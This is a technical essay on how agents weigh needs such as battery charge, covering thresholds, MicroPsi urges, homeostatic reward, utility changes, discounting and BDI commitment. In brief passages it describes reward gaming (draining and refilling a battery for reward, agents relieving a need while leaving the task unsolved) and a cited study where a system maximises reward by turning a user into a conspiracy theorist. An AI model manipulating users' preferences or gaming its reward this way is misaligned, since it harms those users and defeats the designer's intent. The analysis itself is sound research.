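| Start at waypoint 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to waypoint 2 | 92 | 16 | 8 |
| Go to waypoint 3 | 82 | 36 | 18 |
| Go to waypoint 5 | 72 | 56 | 28 |
| Go to waypoint 4 | 62 | 76 | 38 |
| Calibrate the camera | 61 | 96 | 38 |
| Photograph objective 2 | 56 | 116 | 38 |
| Take a panorama | 51 | 0 | 38 |
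| Calibrate again | 50 | 20 | 38 |
| Go to waypoint 5 | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| Go to waypoint 3 | 30 | 60 | 58 |

After the rover photographs objective 2, the time since the last panorama exceeds 100. The rover creates a goal to take another, and the planner adds it to the plan. When the rover later reaches waypoint 3, it has 30 units of charge and creates a goal to recharge.

By then the rover has just left a recharge point. It had exactly 40 units at waypoint 5, which isn't below the threshold of 40, so it didn't recharge. It now has to spend 20 units on a detour back. With a threshold of 41, it would have recharged on the spot. The rover also misses a chance to fix its position. At waypoint 3, the only place where it can do this, it has travelled 58 units, just under the threshold of 60. On the way back to waypoint 5 the total reaches 68, and the rover creates a goal that it could have met before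 leaving waypoint 3. Norman and Long's alarms address this problem by temporarily becoming more intense when the agent is in the right place to achieve the goal.

Coddington notes a worse failure, in which the rover can run out of charge after creating the goal to recharge but before achieving it. The planner often makes this more likely by putting the new goal at the end of the plan, and its plans sometimes include pointless trips back and forth. The suggested remedies are more cautious thresholds and a planner that deals with such goals first. Importance has no effect in this run because the component that would use it to choose between competing goals was left for future work, as was deciding which goals to give up when the rover can't achieve them all.

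### Needs inside the planner

In Coddington's second design, the planner keeps track of the resources and treats the thresholds as conditions on each action. The rover may move to another waypoint only if it will arrive with at least 40 units of charge and the time and distance totals will stay within their limits. Under these rules, it couldn't have left waypoint 5 with 40 units, because it would have reached waypoint 3 with 30. The planner would have had to add a recharge first.

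This prevents the rover from noticing a need too late, but it makes planning much harder. Coddington tested three planners on the problem. Metric-FF found no plan, LPG-td ran out of time after 30 minutes, and SGPlan produced a plan that broke no limits but contained unnecessary actions. Metric-FF and LPG-td quickly found plans when only one or two of the four motivations were in the planner. Without the recharge point at waypoint 5, even SGPlan found no plan unless the battery could hold more charge.

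The second design also makes the rover less independent. Its planner manages the battery only as part of a plan for some other goal, so a rover with no instructions does nothing. A rover with the first design keeps taking pictures and sending them to the lander while out of contact with Earth.

Coddington proposes a hybrid in which the planner handles battery charge and position, because failures there can cripple the rover, while separate motivations handle pictures and storage, where a delay does less harm. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is limited to one small map. Coddington doesn't report how often the first design ran out of charge, so it isn't clear how much safer the slower planning made the rover.

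The second design is easy to adapt to the delivery robot. The planner would reject any move that left the robot with too little charge to return to the dock. Unlike MADbot's fixed threshold of 40, this limit depends on the robot's position, so the robot could use the last of its charge as it reached the dock.

### Urges in MicroPsi

MicroPsi is a cognitive architecture, a general design for a mind, based on psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory. In *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, Bach (2016) explains that every goal of a MicroPsi agent serves some built-in demand. These demands include food, water and physical integrity; social needs such as affiliation; and cognitive needs such as competence and certainty. The demands are fixed, but the agent learns which situations satisfy them.

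Each demand *d* has a current value *c*<sub>*d*</sub>, a target value *v*<sub>*d*</sub> and a critical value *v*<sub>0</sub>, at which the system may stop working. Bach defines two quantities from these:

urge<sub>*d*</sub> = |*v*<sub>*d*</sub> − *c*<sub>*d*</sub>|

urgency<sub>*d*</sub> = |*v*<sub>*d*</sub> − *c*<sub>*d*</sub>| / |*v*<sub>*d*</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>|

The urge is the size of the deficit, and the urgency is the deficit as a fraction of the largest one the agent can survive. The delivery robot has a target of 20 units and a critical value of 0, so with 9 units left, its urge is 11 and its urgency is 0.55. With 5 units left, its urge is 15 and its urgency is 0.75. To compare different needs, the agent multiplies each urge by a weight. The needs don't form a hierarchy, so none has to be satisfied before others count. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) adopted this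 feature of MicroPsi to correct its earlier account of needs.

An urge becomes a motive when the agent has a goal that would satisfy it and a plan for getting there. As Bach describes it, the strength of a motive is

strength = reward × urgency × probability of success / cost

and the strongest motive takes control. This formula brings in several of Beaudoin and Sloman's distinctions, since the reward can represent importance, and a low cost can represent an opportunity.

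Its urgency is different from theirs, though, because it contains no time. For a single need with fixed limits, urgency is just the urge divided by a constant, so it adds information only when the agent compares needs with different ranges. On the robot's way back to the dock, this urgency rises from 0.55 to 0.75 while the time left to act is unchanged. (Later versions of MicroPsi do take the remaining time into account.)

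Dividing by the cost causes a more serious problem for a battery. Suppose recharging has a reward of 10 and is sure to succeed, and its cost is the number of moves to the dock. With 9 units left, the motive to recharge has a strength of 10 × 0.55 / 4 = 1.4 at position 4 but only 0.7 at position 8. The robot has only one unit to spare at position 8, so it needs to recharge more urgently there, but its motive is half as strong. The formula works for needs such as hunger, where a near meal is more attractive than a distant one and the agent can look for another. It doesn't work well when travelling to the only supply uses up what the agent has left.

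Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, adapt this approach to agents that hold conversations. Their agent's needs include competence, reducing uncertainty and staying within legitimate bounds, and it tries to keep each one within an acceptable range instead of maximising it. The urge for need *i* is

*u*<sub>*i*</sub> = ω<sub>*i*</sub> φ<sub>*i*</sub>(gap<sub>*i*</sub>)

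where ω<sub>*i*</sub> is a weight, and φ<sub>*i*</sub> is a curve that can be nearly flat for small gaps and steep for larger ones. A robot with such a curve would pay almost no attention to its battery at 15 units and a great deal at 5. Urgency also affects how the agent decides. A very urgent need shifts the balance towards a quick response to that need alone, and otherwise the agent spends more time comparing actions against all its goals. A user in crisis, they say, can't wait for a long calculation.

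### Switching back and forth

Switching goals at a single threshold can stop an agent from ever finishing its task. Suppose the delivery robot gives priority to recharging whenever its gauge reads below 10, and to delivery otherwise. It reaches the dock with 5 units, charges for one time step to 10, and sets off for the office. After one move it has 9 units, so it turns back. It reaches the dock with 8 units, charges to 13 and sets off again, getting as far as position 4 before the charge falls to 9. It returns to the dock with 5 units and repeats the same cycle of 12 time steps indefinitely, so it never runs out of charge but never delivers the parcel.

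The simplest fix is a second threshold for when to stop recharging. If the robot starts recharging below 10 units but doesn't stop until the battery is full, it leaves with 20 units and reaches the office with 12. MADbot's rover avoids the problem the same way, because recharging always restores its battery to 100.

MicroPsi uses a more general method. The agent subtracts a selection threshold from any new urge before the urge can interrupt what the agent is doing. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the robot is acting on a delivery urge of 10. If the robot compares the reduced urge with the current one, a recharging urge has to exceed 13 to take over. The threshold then applies to delivery, so the robot won't switch back until the recharging urge falls below 7. Changes in the recharging urge between 7 and 13 don't make the robot switch goals.

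The drawback of a selection threshold is that the robot reacts later. On its first trip, *assess* gave recharging a value of 12. With a threshold of 3, that wouldn't have been enough to turn the robot round at position 4, and it had only two more moves before it was too late. MicroPsi's threshold also rises with the strength and urgency of the current motive, and falls when the agent has a poor record of satisfying its needs. An agent pursuing something urgent is therefore harder to interrupt. Coddington describes the same conflict in MADbot, which must not replan after every small change but must still react in time, and suggests adjusting the thresholds to how busy the agent is.

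No setting of the threshold removes this conflict, because the same threshold applies to a small fluctuation and to the last chance to turn back. Terminal urgency could separate the two. A robot that tracked its spare charge could ignore most changes in the gauge but still respond when one more move would leave it unable to return.

### Drives as a source of reward

The mechanisms so far start from formulas that a designer has written. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns what to do about its needs from rewards, and the rewards come from the needs themselves. A drive is an internal quantity that grows as some need goes unmet. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive, an idea that psychologists had developed by the 1940s. In a simple version, the drive is the square of the deficit:

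*D* = (*v* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>

*r* = *D*<sub>before</sub> − *D*<sub>after</sub>

Squaring the deficit makes the same supply worth more to an agent that has less. If MADbot's rover has 90 units out of 100, its deficit is 10, and gaining 5 units is worth 10<sup>2</sup> − 5<sup>2</sup> = 75. With 60 units, its deficit is 40, and the same 5 units are worth 40<sup>2</sup> − 35<sup>2</sup> = 375, five times as much. If the drive were just the deficit, both gains would be worth 5. The formula is the same in both cases, so urgency may not need a changing utility function.

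For the delivery robot, the various measures compare as follows:

| Charge | MicroPsi urge | MicroPsi urgency | Squared drive | Reward for the next 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0.25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 100 | 75 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.75 | 225 | 125 |
| 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 400 | 175 |

The theory is meant to explain animal behaviour, and it fits the well-known pattern that food is most enjoyable on an empty stomach, less so as the animal fills up, and can even become unpleasant. With a squared drive, eating beyond the target increases the deviation again, so the reward becomes negative.

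As with the extra reward for moving towards the office, the reward has to count increases in the drive as well as reductions, or the robot could collect reward forever by draining and refilling its battery. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total reward is

Σ<sub>*t*≥0</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> *r*<sub>*t*</sub> = *D*<sub>0</sub> − (1 − γ) Σ<sub>*t*≥1</sub> γ<sup>*t*−1</sup> *D*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *D*<sub>*t*</sub> is the drive at time *t*. The initial drive, *D*<sub>0</sub>, is fixed, so the agent gets the most reward by keeping its future drive as low as possible.

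This gives learning an advantage over a fixed rule. The reward depends only on the charge, but a learner such as the Q-learner described earlier also accounts for what happens next. It can learn that 9 units are plenty at position 1 but barely enough at position 8, and it can learn to recharge before the deficit is large. However, the formula adds no special penalty for running out of charge. Using the last unit raises the drive only from 361 to 400. The greater harm is that the drive then stays at 400 if the robot is away from the dock, and a robot without a model of this has to get stranded, at least in simulation, to learn it.

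If its drive were the only source of reward, the delivery robot would sit at the dock with a full battery, where its drive is zero. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) similarly relieved an internal need and left the task unsolved. The designer therefore has to add a large enough reward for delivery. With γ = 0.99, the robot loses about 15 in discounted reward on a trip from the dock to the office and back, followed by a full recharge. The delivery reward is also discounted because it comes partway through the trip, so it has to be about 16 before the robot will leave the dock.

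### Hand-set weights

All these mechanisms depend on numbers that someone has to choose. Suppose the robot values delivery at 10 and recharging at a weight *w* times the missing charge, and always charges fully once it reaches the dock. With *w* = 1, it turns back when its charge falls to 9, as it did on its first trip. With *w* = 0.5, recharging can't outweigh delivery however low the charge falls, so on the first trip the robot would deliver the parcel and then get stranded. With *w* = 2, it turns back at 14 units, so even with a full battery it would get only as far as position 6 and never deliver anything.

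The right weight also depends on the building. If there were a second dock beside the office, *w* = 0.5 would be better on the first trip, since the robot could deliver the parcel and then charge immediately. With *w* = 1, it would go back unnecessarily.

Morignot and Hayes-Roth, in *Why does an Agent Act*, faced this problem with a real office robot and its simulation. The robot has five motivations, adapted from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's list of human needs: battery level, safety, helping others, achieving its own goals, and exploring. It scores a possible reasoning step by multiplying each motivation's weight by the motivation's current strength and the step's relevance to it, then adding the five products. The strength of the battery motivation grows exponentially as the charge runs down. If that strength passes a threshold and no current goal would help, the robot creates a goal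 to recharge.

In one of Morignot and Hayes-Roth's scenarios, the robot is on its way to deliver a book and some photocopies when its battery motivation passes the threshold. It goes to the nearest outlet, recharges, and resumes its original plan. Changing the weights on its motivations changes how it behaves. Morignot and Hayes-Roth compare an agent that puts learning above its physical needs to a starving artist, and one that puts achievement above safety to a tank on a battlefield. They suggest raising the weight on the battery motivation in a building with few outlets, and they allow the robot to change its own weights when it recognises what kind of building it is in.

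A larger set of needs requires many more such choices. Bach's *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* gives each need a weight and three further settings, which control how quickly it grows by itself and how strongly it reacts to success and failure. For the eight demands in Bach's slides, that makes 32 numbers. MicroPsi's six modulators, which control, for example, arousal and attention, have at least four settings each, bringing the total to at least 56. In *Extended Ramp Goal Module*, Gaudl and Bryson see the growing number of control parameters as an obstacle to using complex characters in games, and propose a more lightweight way of choosing between behaviours, based on biological models of dopamine cells.

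Bach uses these settings to represent differences in personality. For example, an agent that loses confidence quickly and takes failure badly resembles a neurotic person. A researcher modelling people can check the settings against human behaviour, but the designer of a delivery robot has nothing similar to check them against. Morignot and Hayes-Roth showed that weighted motivations could control a robot, but not that any set of weights was a good one. They say that the robot always does the right thing "from its point of view", and that a set of weights that suits one environment may perform badly in another. To compare sets of weights, they planned to define a performance measure that depended only on the environment, not on the robot's motivations.

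## Whether urgency needs a changing utility function

Fulbright includes *assess* in the agent's cycle because the goal "recharge batteries" becomes more important as the charge falls. But an agent whose utilities never change might also come to put recharging first, if it can work out what a full battery will allow it to do. In a smaller version of the delivery robot's problem, which can be solved exactly, such an agent does come to put recharging first.

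### A battery with three units

Suppose the robot's battery holds three units. In each time step the robot can either make a delivery, which uses one unit, or recharge, which fills the battery. The utility function is fixed, so a delivery always gives a reward of 1 and recharging always gives 0. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. At zero charge the robot is permanently stuck and gets no more rewards.

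If the robot delivers at charge 3 and charge 2 and recharges at charge 1, the Bellman equation gives

*V*(3) = 1 + 0.9 *V*(2)

*V*(2) = 1 + 0.9 *V*(1)

*V*(1) = 0.9 *V*(3)

Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives *V*(3) = 1.9 + 0.729 *V*(3), so *V*(3) = 1.9/0.271, or about 7.01. *V*(2) is then about 6.68 and *V*(1) about 6.31. Comparing the two actions at each level confirms that no other policy does better:

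| Charge | Value of delivering now | Value of recharging now | Recharging minus delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.01 | 6.31 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 6.68 | 6.31 | −0.37 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.31 | +5.31 |

The robot's priority changes at charge 1 while its utility function stays the same. Recharging has only instrumental value, as a means to later deliveries. The last column is a fair measure of urgency, and it rises as the battery empties, as Fulbright expects. But the value of recharging is 6.31 at every charge level, because recharging always leads to a full battery one step later. The value of delivering does change, and it falls sharply at charge 1 because that delivery would be the robot's last.

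Fulbright's claim is therefore true if a goal's "utility value" means how strongly the agent should prefer that goal to the alternatives, but the claim is not a reason to change the utility function.

The flip also depends on the discount factor γ. Recharging at charge 1 is better only if γ + γ<sup>2</sup> + γ<sup>3</sup> exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.54. With a lower γ, the robot should make three deliveries and let the battery die. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, reached a similar result for a robot that travels between a charging station and a work site and earns discounted reward only while it works. They argue that the robot should stop working only when it has exactly enough energy left to get back or when it has none. Running flat is better if discounting is steep or the journey is long, and they give rescue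 missions as an example. In the three-unit problem with γ at 0.9, running flat would be better if recharging took ten steps instead of one.

This assumes that the owner cares only about the work. An owner who also cares about losing the robot can subtract a penalty for getting stuck, and the utility function is still fixed.

### A rule that rewrites utilities

Now suppose *assess* sets the utility of recharging to (1 − charge/3)<sup>2</sup> and the utility of delivering to 0.3 at each step, and the robot takes the action with the higher utility. The utility of recharging is 0 at charge 3, 0.11 at charge 2 and 0.44 at charge 1, so this robot also delivers twice and then recharges, and an observer couldn't tell the two robots apart on an ordinary day.

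The two robots choose differently when the task is about to end. Suppose the charge is 1 and there is one step left. The fixed-utility robot gets 1 for delivering and 0 for recharging, so it delivers. The rule-driven robot still compares 0.3 with 0.44, so it recharges, even though it will never use the added charge. With two steps left, the fixed-utility robot again delivers, because recharging first would delay its only delivery and reduce the value to 0.9. With three steps left it recharges, because the two deliveries that follow are worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71.

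The fixed-utility robot adjusts because recharging is useful to it only for making later deliveries possible. The rule instead gives recharging a value of its own. That value was a good substitute for the instrumental one while there were always more deliveries to make, but the formula still includes it when there are none.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the rule, because the fixed-utility robot delivers on the last step only if its model includes the end of the task. Without that information, it would recharge too. Fulbright's *assess* also receives the contents of every store, so a designer could make the rule depend on the time remaining. The example therefore counts only against this rule, not against every possible *assess*. But the designer would have to anticipate the end of the task, a second dock, a slower charger and anything else that affects the value of charge, and write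 each into the rule. A planner needs only a correct model of these things. MADbot's two designs, one with needs outside the planner and one with needs inside it, differ in much the same way.

### Utilities that depend on need

In the three-unit problem, the reward for recharging is the same at every charge level. A fixed utility function can also give the same event different values depending on the agent's condition. *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* (Liu and Schubert, 2011) describes an agent called ME that explores a simulated world, searching a few actions ahead for the sequence with the most reward. The value of drinking is 4 times ME's thirst, so a drink is worth 8 at a thirst of 2 and 20 at a thirst of 5. The function stays the same even though the utility of a drink rises with need.

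Liu and Schubert also tried overriding such values. They raised the rewards for one consumption goal and the steps towards it, and set most other rewards to zero. ME pursued the goal doggedly, ignored opportunities along the way and ended up with much less utility overall. Because the experiment made both changes at once, it doesn't show which one lowered the utility.

The drive-based rewards described earlier work like ME's thirst, because the need changes while the drive function stays the same. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) shows that seeking such rewards keeps an animal's body near its target state only if the animal discounts future rewards. Without discounting, a later fall in the drive can cancel any rise, so the total reward depends only on the drive at the start and end. A policy that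 nearly starves the animal along the way then gets the same total reward as one that keeps it fed, if both end at the same drive level.

Their simulated animal also learns to act before it has any deficit. A cue precedes an injection of alcohol, which lowers the animal's body temperature, and the animal learns to start warming itself at the cue. Its temperature is still normal then, so a rule that calculated urgency from the current deficit would give zero. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same approach to eating over long periods.

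Biologists who study animal behaviour had already found that one fixed standard can produce shifting priorities. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, consider a vole that can stay under cover or come out for food when a predator may be near. They measure everything in a single currency, the expected number of surviving offspring. Let *V*(*y*) be that number for a vole with energy reserves *y* at the next time step. A vole with reserves *x* uses one unit whatever it does. If it comes out, it gains *e* units but dies with probability *z*. It should come out if

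*V*(*x* + *e* − 1) − *V*(*x* − 1) > *z* *V*(*x* + *e* − 1)

The left side is the expected gain from the food, and the right side is the expected loss from predation. As an invented example, suppose *z* is 0.2. If food would raise a hungry vole's expected offspring from 2 to 5, the gain of 3 exceeds the loss of 1, so the vole should come out. If food would raise a well-fed vole's expected offspring from 8 to 9, the gain of 1 is less than the loss of 1.8, so it should stay put. In many cases, the vole should take the risk when its reserves fall below a critical level. That level can depend on the time of day, because an animal that feeds by day must reach dusk with enough energy for the night.

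### Putting the cause of the change into the state

If an agent's utilities change with its charge, its thirst or the time, one can add that quantity to the state and write a single utility function of the larger state. The battery rule is already such a function, since (1 − charge/3)<sup>2</sup> gives a fixed number for each charge.

The cause may also be something that happened earlier. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, state exactly when one can replace a reward that depends on history with one that depends only on the current state. Each state of the new problem stands for an original state together with some information about the past, and four conditions must hold:

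- The new starting state stands for the original one.
- The same actions are available in each new state as in the original state it stands for.
- If an action can lead from one original state to another, every version of the first leads to exactly one version of the second, with the same probability.
- The reward in each new state equals the original reward for the history that led there.

Any policy for the new problem then corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original, with the same value. If the robot should earn a reward only for the day's first delivery, one extra bit is enough, doubling the number of states from 1,386 to 2,772. A countdown from 100 steps to 0 would raise it to 139,986. Thiébaux and colleagues warn that building the larger problem by hand can be very difficult and that many solution methods slow down as it grows. They wrote software that builds it automatically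 from a description of the rewarded behaviour in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a version for reward functions that change, including in response to the agent's actions. They study AI systems that serve people whose preferences shift, but the proof is general. They include the whole history in the state, including which reward function was in force at each step, and give zero reward until the last step, when the agent receives the utility of the complete run. This works for any utility function over runs of a fixed length.

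However, the proof needs that utility function as an input. If the agent's utilities at different times disagree, someone has to decide which of them count, and enlarging the state doesn't settle this. Judging each step by the utilities in force at that step, the obvious choice, can reward the agent for changing them. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first rates this at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at 100. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy by this standard is to keep showing them.

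The battery rule has the same flaw if the robot plans ahead using the rule's numbers as rewards, because the robot could then earn 0.44 each time it drained and refilled its battery.

Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to all the reward functions that could arise. Bob's case is ambiguous, but the three-unit battery case isn't, because at charge 3 the robot already favors recharging when it gets to charge 1. It never has to choose between an earlier and a later standard. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues think it debatable whether a person's reward function changes when they don't want breakfast just after eating it, and they think such effects should generally not count as a change. Deliberate changes to one's own utilities are harder cases, because the old and new standards may conflict.

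### Discounting from a moving present

Some changes in utility depend only on how far away an outcome is. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, separates two reasons for giving a future date a particular weight. A person may look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and this weight stays the same as the day approaches. A model can include the calendar date in its state like any other fact. The person may also give the champagne more weight simply because the day is getting closer. The same glass then has one weight in August and another in September, so a plan that was best in August may not be best in September, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

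Strotz proved that, when weights depend on distance in this way, the person will keep to their plans in general only if they discount at a constant rate, as the battery robot does with its factor of 0.9. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents whose way of discounting changes with age. If *d*<sup>*k*</sup><sub>*t*</sub> is the weight that the agent at time *k* gives to a reward at time *t*, its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if

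*d*<sup>*k*</sup><sub>*t*</sub> = α<sub>*k*</sub> *d*<sup>1</sup><sub>*t*</sub> for all *t* ≥ *k*

The factor α<sub>*k*</sub> may differ from one time to the next, but it must be the same for all future dates, so their relative importance never changes. An agent that cares equally about everything before a fixed closing time meets this condition, but one that always cares about only the current step and the next does not. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still relies on time-consistent discounting when it extends its results beyond a constant discount rate.

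An agent that breaks the condition can end up with no reward. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows from 1/2 now to 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. If the agent always looks just two steps ahead, it keeps waiting for the next, larger reward and never collects anything. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 waits twice and takes 3/4.

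A moving window can also be harmless, as it is for the battery robot. If the robot looks three steps ahead at charge 2, its best plan is to deliver twice and get stuck, which is worth 1.9 within the window. At charge 1, the window has moved forward a step. Recharging is now worth 1.71 and delivering is worth 1, so the robot changes its plan and recharges. With a two-step window, it would have delivered and got stuck. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, and that serious trouble seems rare because most games don't reward endless delay.

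Strotz describes two ways a person can deal with inconsistency that they foresee. They can restrict their own later choices, as Strotz did by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Or they can choose the best plan that they will actually carry out, which Lattimore and Hutter treat as a game between the agent's present and future selves. For example, an agent can take 4 now, or take 1 and then choose between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. At first it weights the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, but at the second step it will weight the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

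| Rewards received | Value at the first step | Value at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

The agent prefers the last sequence, but it knows its later self would take the 3, so it takes 4 now. It would give up as much as 1 in value at the first step to commit its later self to the sequence it prefers.

Suppose the tempting 3 were only 1. The later self would then wait for the final 3, so the agent would go on. Lowering a reward the agent collects in neither case changes its choice. A fixed utility over the rewards received would have to rank 4 above the sequence 1, 1, 3 in one case and below it in the other. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar pair of cases to prove that no single set of discount weights can always reproduce such an agent's behaviour.

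A fixed utility function can still fit the agent's choices if it depends on the rewards the agent turned down, or if it assigns a utility of 1 to each action the agent was going to take anyway. But such a function only lists those choices and doesn't identify anything the agent is trying to achieve throughout.

### Changes nobody foresaw

Rewriting is also of little use to an agent that doesn't know what might change its utilities. Suppose the mail room starts sending medicines, and a late delivery now matters far more. If the robot's designer had expected this, the state could include the type of parcel, and the robot could keep more charge in reserve when a medicine was more likely. If nobody had expected it, an observer could still write a single function afterwards that covers parcels before and after the change, but the robot couldn't have planned with it. Something would still have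 to update the robot's utilities when the medicines arrive.

The proofs avoid this problem by assumption. Thiébaux and colleagues start from a reward that is already specified for every possible history. Carroll and colleagues start from a given set of possible reward functions and the probabilities of moving between them. Lattimore and Hutter's game also requires the agent to know exactly how its discounting will change. Strotz thinks that people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and that they will even pay to keep their options open.

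### The case for reassessment

*Assess* is most useful when full planning is infeasible. The battery rule needs one short calculation per step, and that calculation doesn't get longer with more doors in the corridor. According to Wawerla and Vaughan, the standard way to decide when a robot should recharge is even simpler, a fixed threshold on its energy. In their earlier work on a realistic surveying task, an adaptive threshold got more work done than a fixed one, and maximising the rate of energy intake did much better than either. Many designers evidently accept the fixed threshold's weaker performance because the rule is simple.

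Animals seem to rely on similar shortcuts. McNamara and colleagues expect natural selection to produce simple rules of thumb that come close to the best policy in the conditions where they evolved. These rules can fail in other conditions. Birds often prefer to sit on the largest egg available, and in experiments this can lead them to try to incubate objects too large to be eggs.

A designer can also combine the two approaches. Liu and Schubert allow ME's rewards to include values for states that merely tend to precede good outcomes, which helps an agent that searches only a few steps ahead. The battery robot with a two-step window gets stuck because it can't see the deliveries that recharging makes possible. If it keeps the reward of 1 for delivering and adds the rule's value for recharging, then at charge 1, recharging and then delivering is worth 0.44 + 0.9 = 1.34, so it recharges instead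 of delivering immediately for 1. At charge 2 and charge 3 it still delivers. If it knows that only one step remains, it compares 1 with 0.44 and correctly delivers. With two steps left, it recharges when it shouldn't and earns 0.1 less.

Numbers like these are also easy to inspect. If the robot turns back unexpectedly, an engineer can look up the current values, see that recharging now has a higher value than delivery, and trace this to the battery's charge. The planner's 6.31 is harder to interpret because it sums over every delivery the robot expects to make. But the engineer must remember that the 0.44 stands in for those deliveries, and must recalculate it when the battery, the building or the length of the working day changes.

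## Adopting, suspending and dropping goals

A robot can change which goal it puts first without gaining or losing any goals, as in the three-unit battery problem. Fulbright's *alter* function also lets the agent rewrite *G*, its set of goals, in every cycle. On the delivery robot's first trip, *alter* returned both goals unchanged. This is usually the right result, since a robot that took up a new goal with every percept would never finish a delivery. But a robot that could never drop a goal would wait outside a locked office indefinitely. Fulbright gives no rule for when to change a goal.

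### Commitment

Research on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents offers several such rules. It builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human planning, in which an intention is a partial plan that a person has committed to. An agent's desires can conflict, but its intentions should be consistent and last long enough to guide its actions.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, expressed this theory in logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their central concept is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal to make φ true if it meets three conditions:

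- It has chosen that φ will be true later.
- It believes that φ is false now.
- It will not give up this choice before it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

They also allow a weaker kind of commitment, which depends on a further condition. For example, the robot might be committed to a delivery only as long as it believes the mail room wants the parcel delivered.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intentions as separate from goals and define three commitment strategies:

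| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until | The robot outside the office |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Waits until it believes the parcel is inside |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible | Also leaves if it learns that the office has closed for good |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Also leaves if the mail room cancels the delivery |

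In this logic, an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable. An open-minded agent therefore gives up on impossible goals as well as cancelled ones.

Rao and Georgeff's single-minded commitment differs slightly from Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal when the agent is unsure whether it can still succeed. If the robot doesn't know whether the office has closed for good, Cohen and Levesque's definition requires it to keep the goal, because it doesn't yet believe that delivery is impossible. Rao and Georgeff's rule allows the robot to drop the intention, because it no longer believes that delivery is possible.

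Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded, so it must eventually believe this. If the office has closed for good, the robot's belief that it has succeeded will be false. If the robot's beliefs are always true, it can't satisfy all the axioms. Blind commitment therefore makes sense only for goals that can't become impossible.

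A single-minded agent is sure to reach its goal only if it keeps believing, until it succeeds, that success is possible. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that an agent can't guarantee this, because it depends partly on the world. They prove the more useful result that an agent eventually achieves what it intends if it performs only intended actions, has true beliefs, and keeps believing as it acts that success is possible. One would expect the last condition to hold in a world without surprises.

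The same result deals with the "Little Nell" problem, in which an agent drops an intention because it expects to succeed. For example, a hero intends to rescue Nell from the railway tracks, predicts that she will be safe, and concludes that he needn't do anything. Rao and Georgeff's agent can work out that it will succeed if it acts on its intention and may fail if it doesn't.

Their logic also separates what an agent intends from the side effects it expects. Someone can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that this always hurts, without intending the pain. The delivery robot knows that every trip drains its battery, but draining the battery isn't one of its goals. If someone else offered to carry the parcel, the robot would have no reason to make the trip just to drain its battery.

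An agent can also combine strategies. Rao and Georgeff suggest one that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means, so it can change its goals but doesn't reconsider a method it has chosen. Open-minded commitment specifies when an intention should end once its goal is gone, but in Fulbright's model, *alter* still has to determine when to drop the goal.

### How often to reconsider

These strategies also leave open how often an agent should check whether its goals still make sense. Checking takes time and may require sensing, which also uses resources. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this question in a simplified version of Tileworld, the grid where holes appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold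 agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time on unnecessary checks. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a plan had become pointless.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent always has a hole to aim for ten steps away, and each hole has a fixed chance of disappearing during each step. The bold agent finds out only when it arrives. The cautious agent checks after every step and sets off for a new hole as soon as the old one disappears. The table gives the average number of holes each agent fills in the time it takes to make 100 moves:

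| Chance of disappearing per step | Bold | Cautious, each check takes 0.1 steps | Cautious, each check takes 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 4.9 | 2.7 |

When checks are quick, the cautious agent does slightly worse than the bold one in the slow world and 40% better in the fast one. If a check takes as long as a move, the bold agent does better in both. The right policy therefore depends on how long a check takes as well as how fast the world changes.

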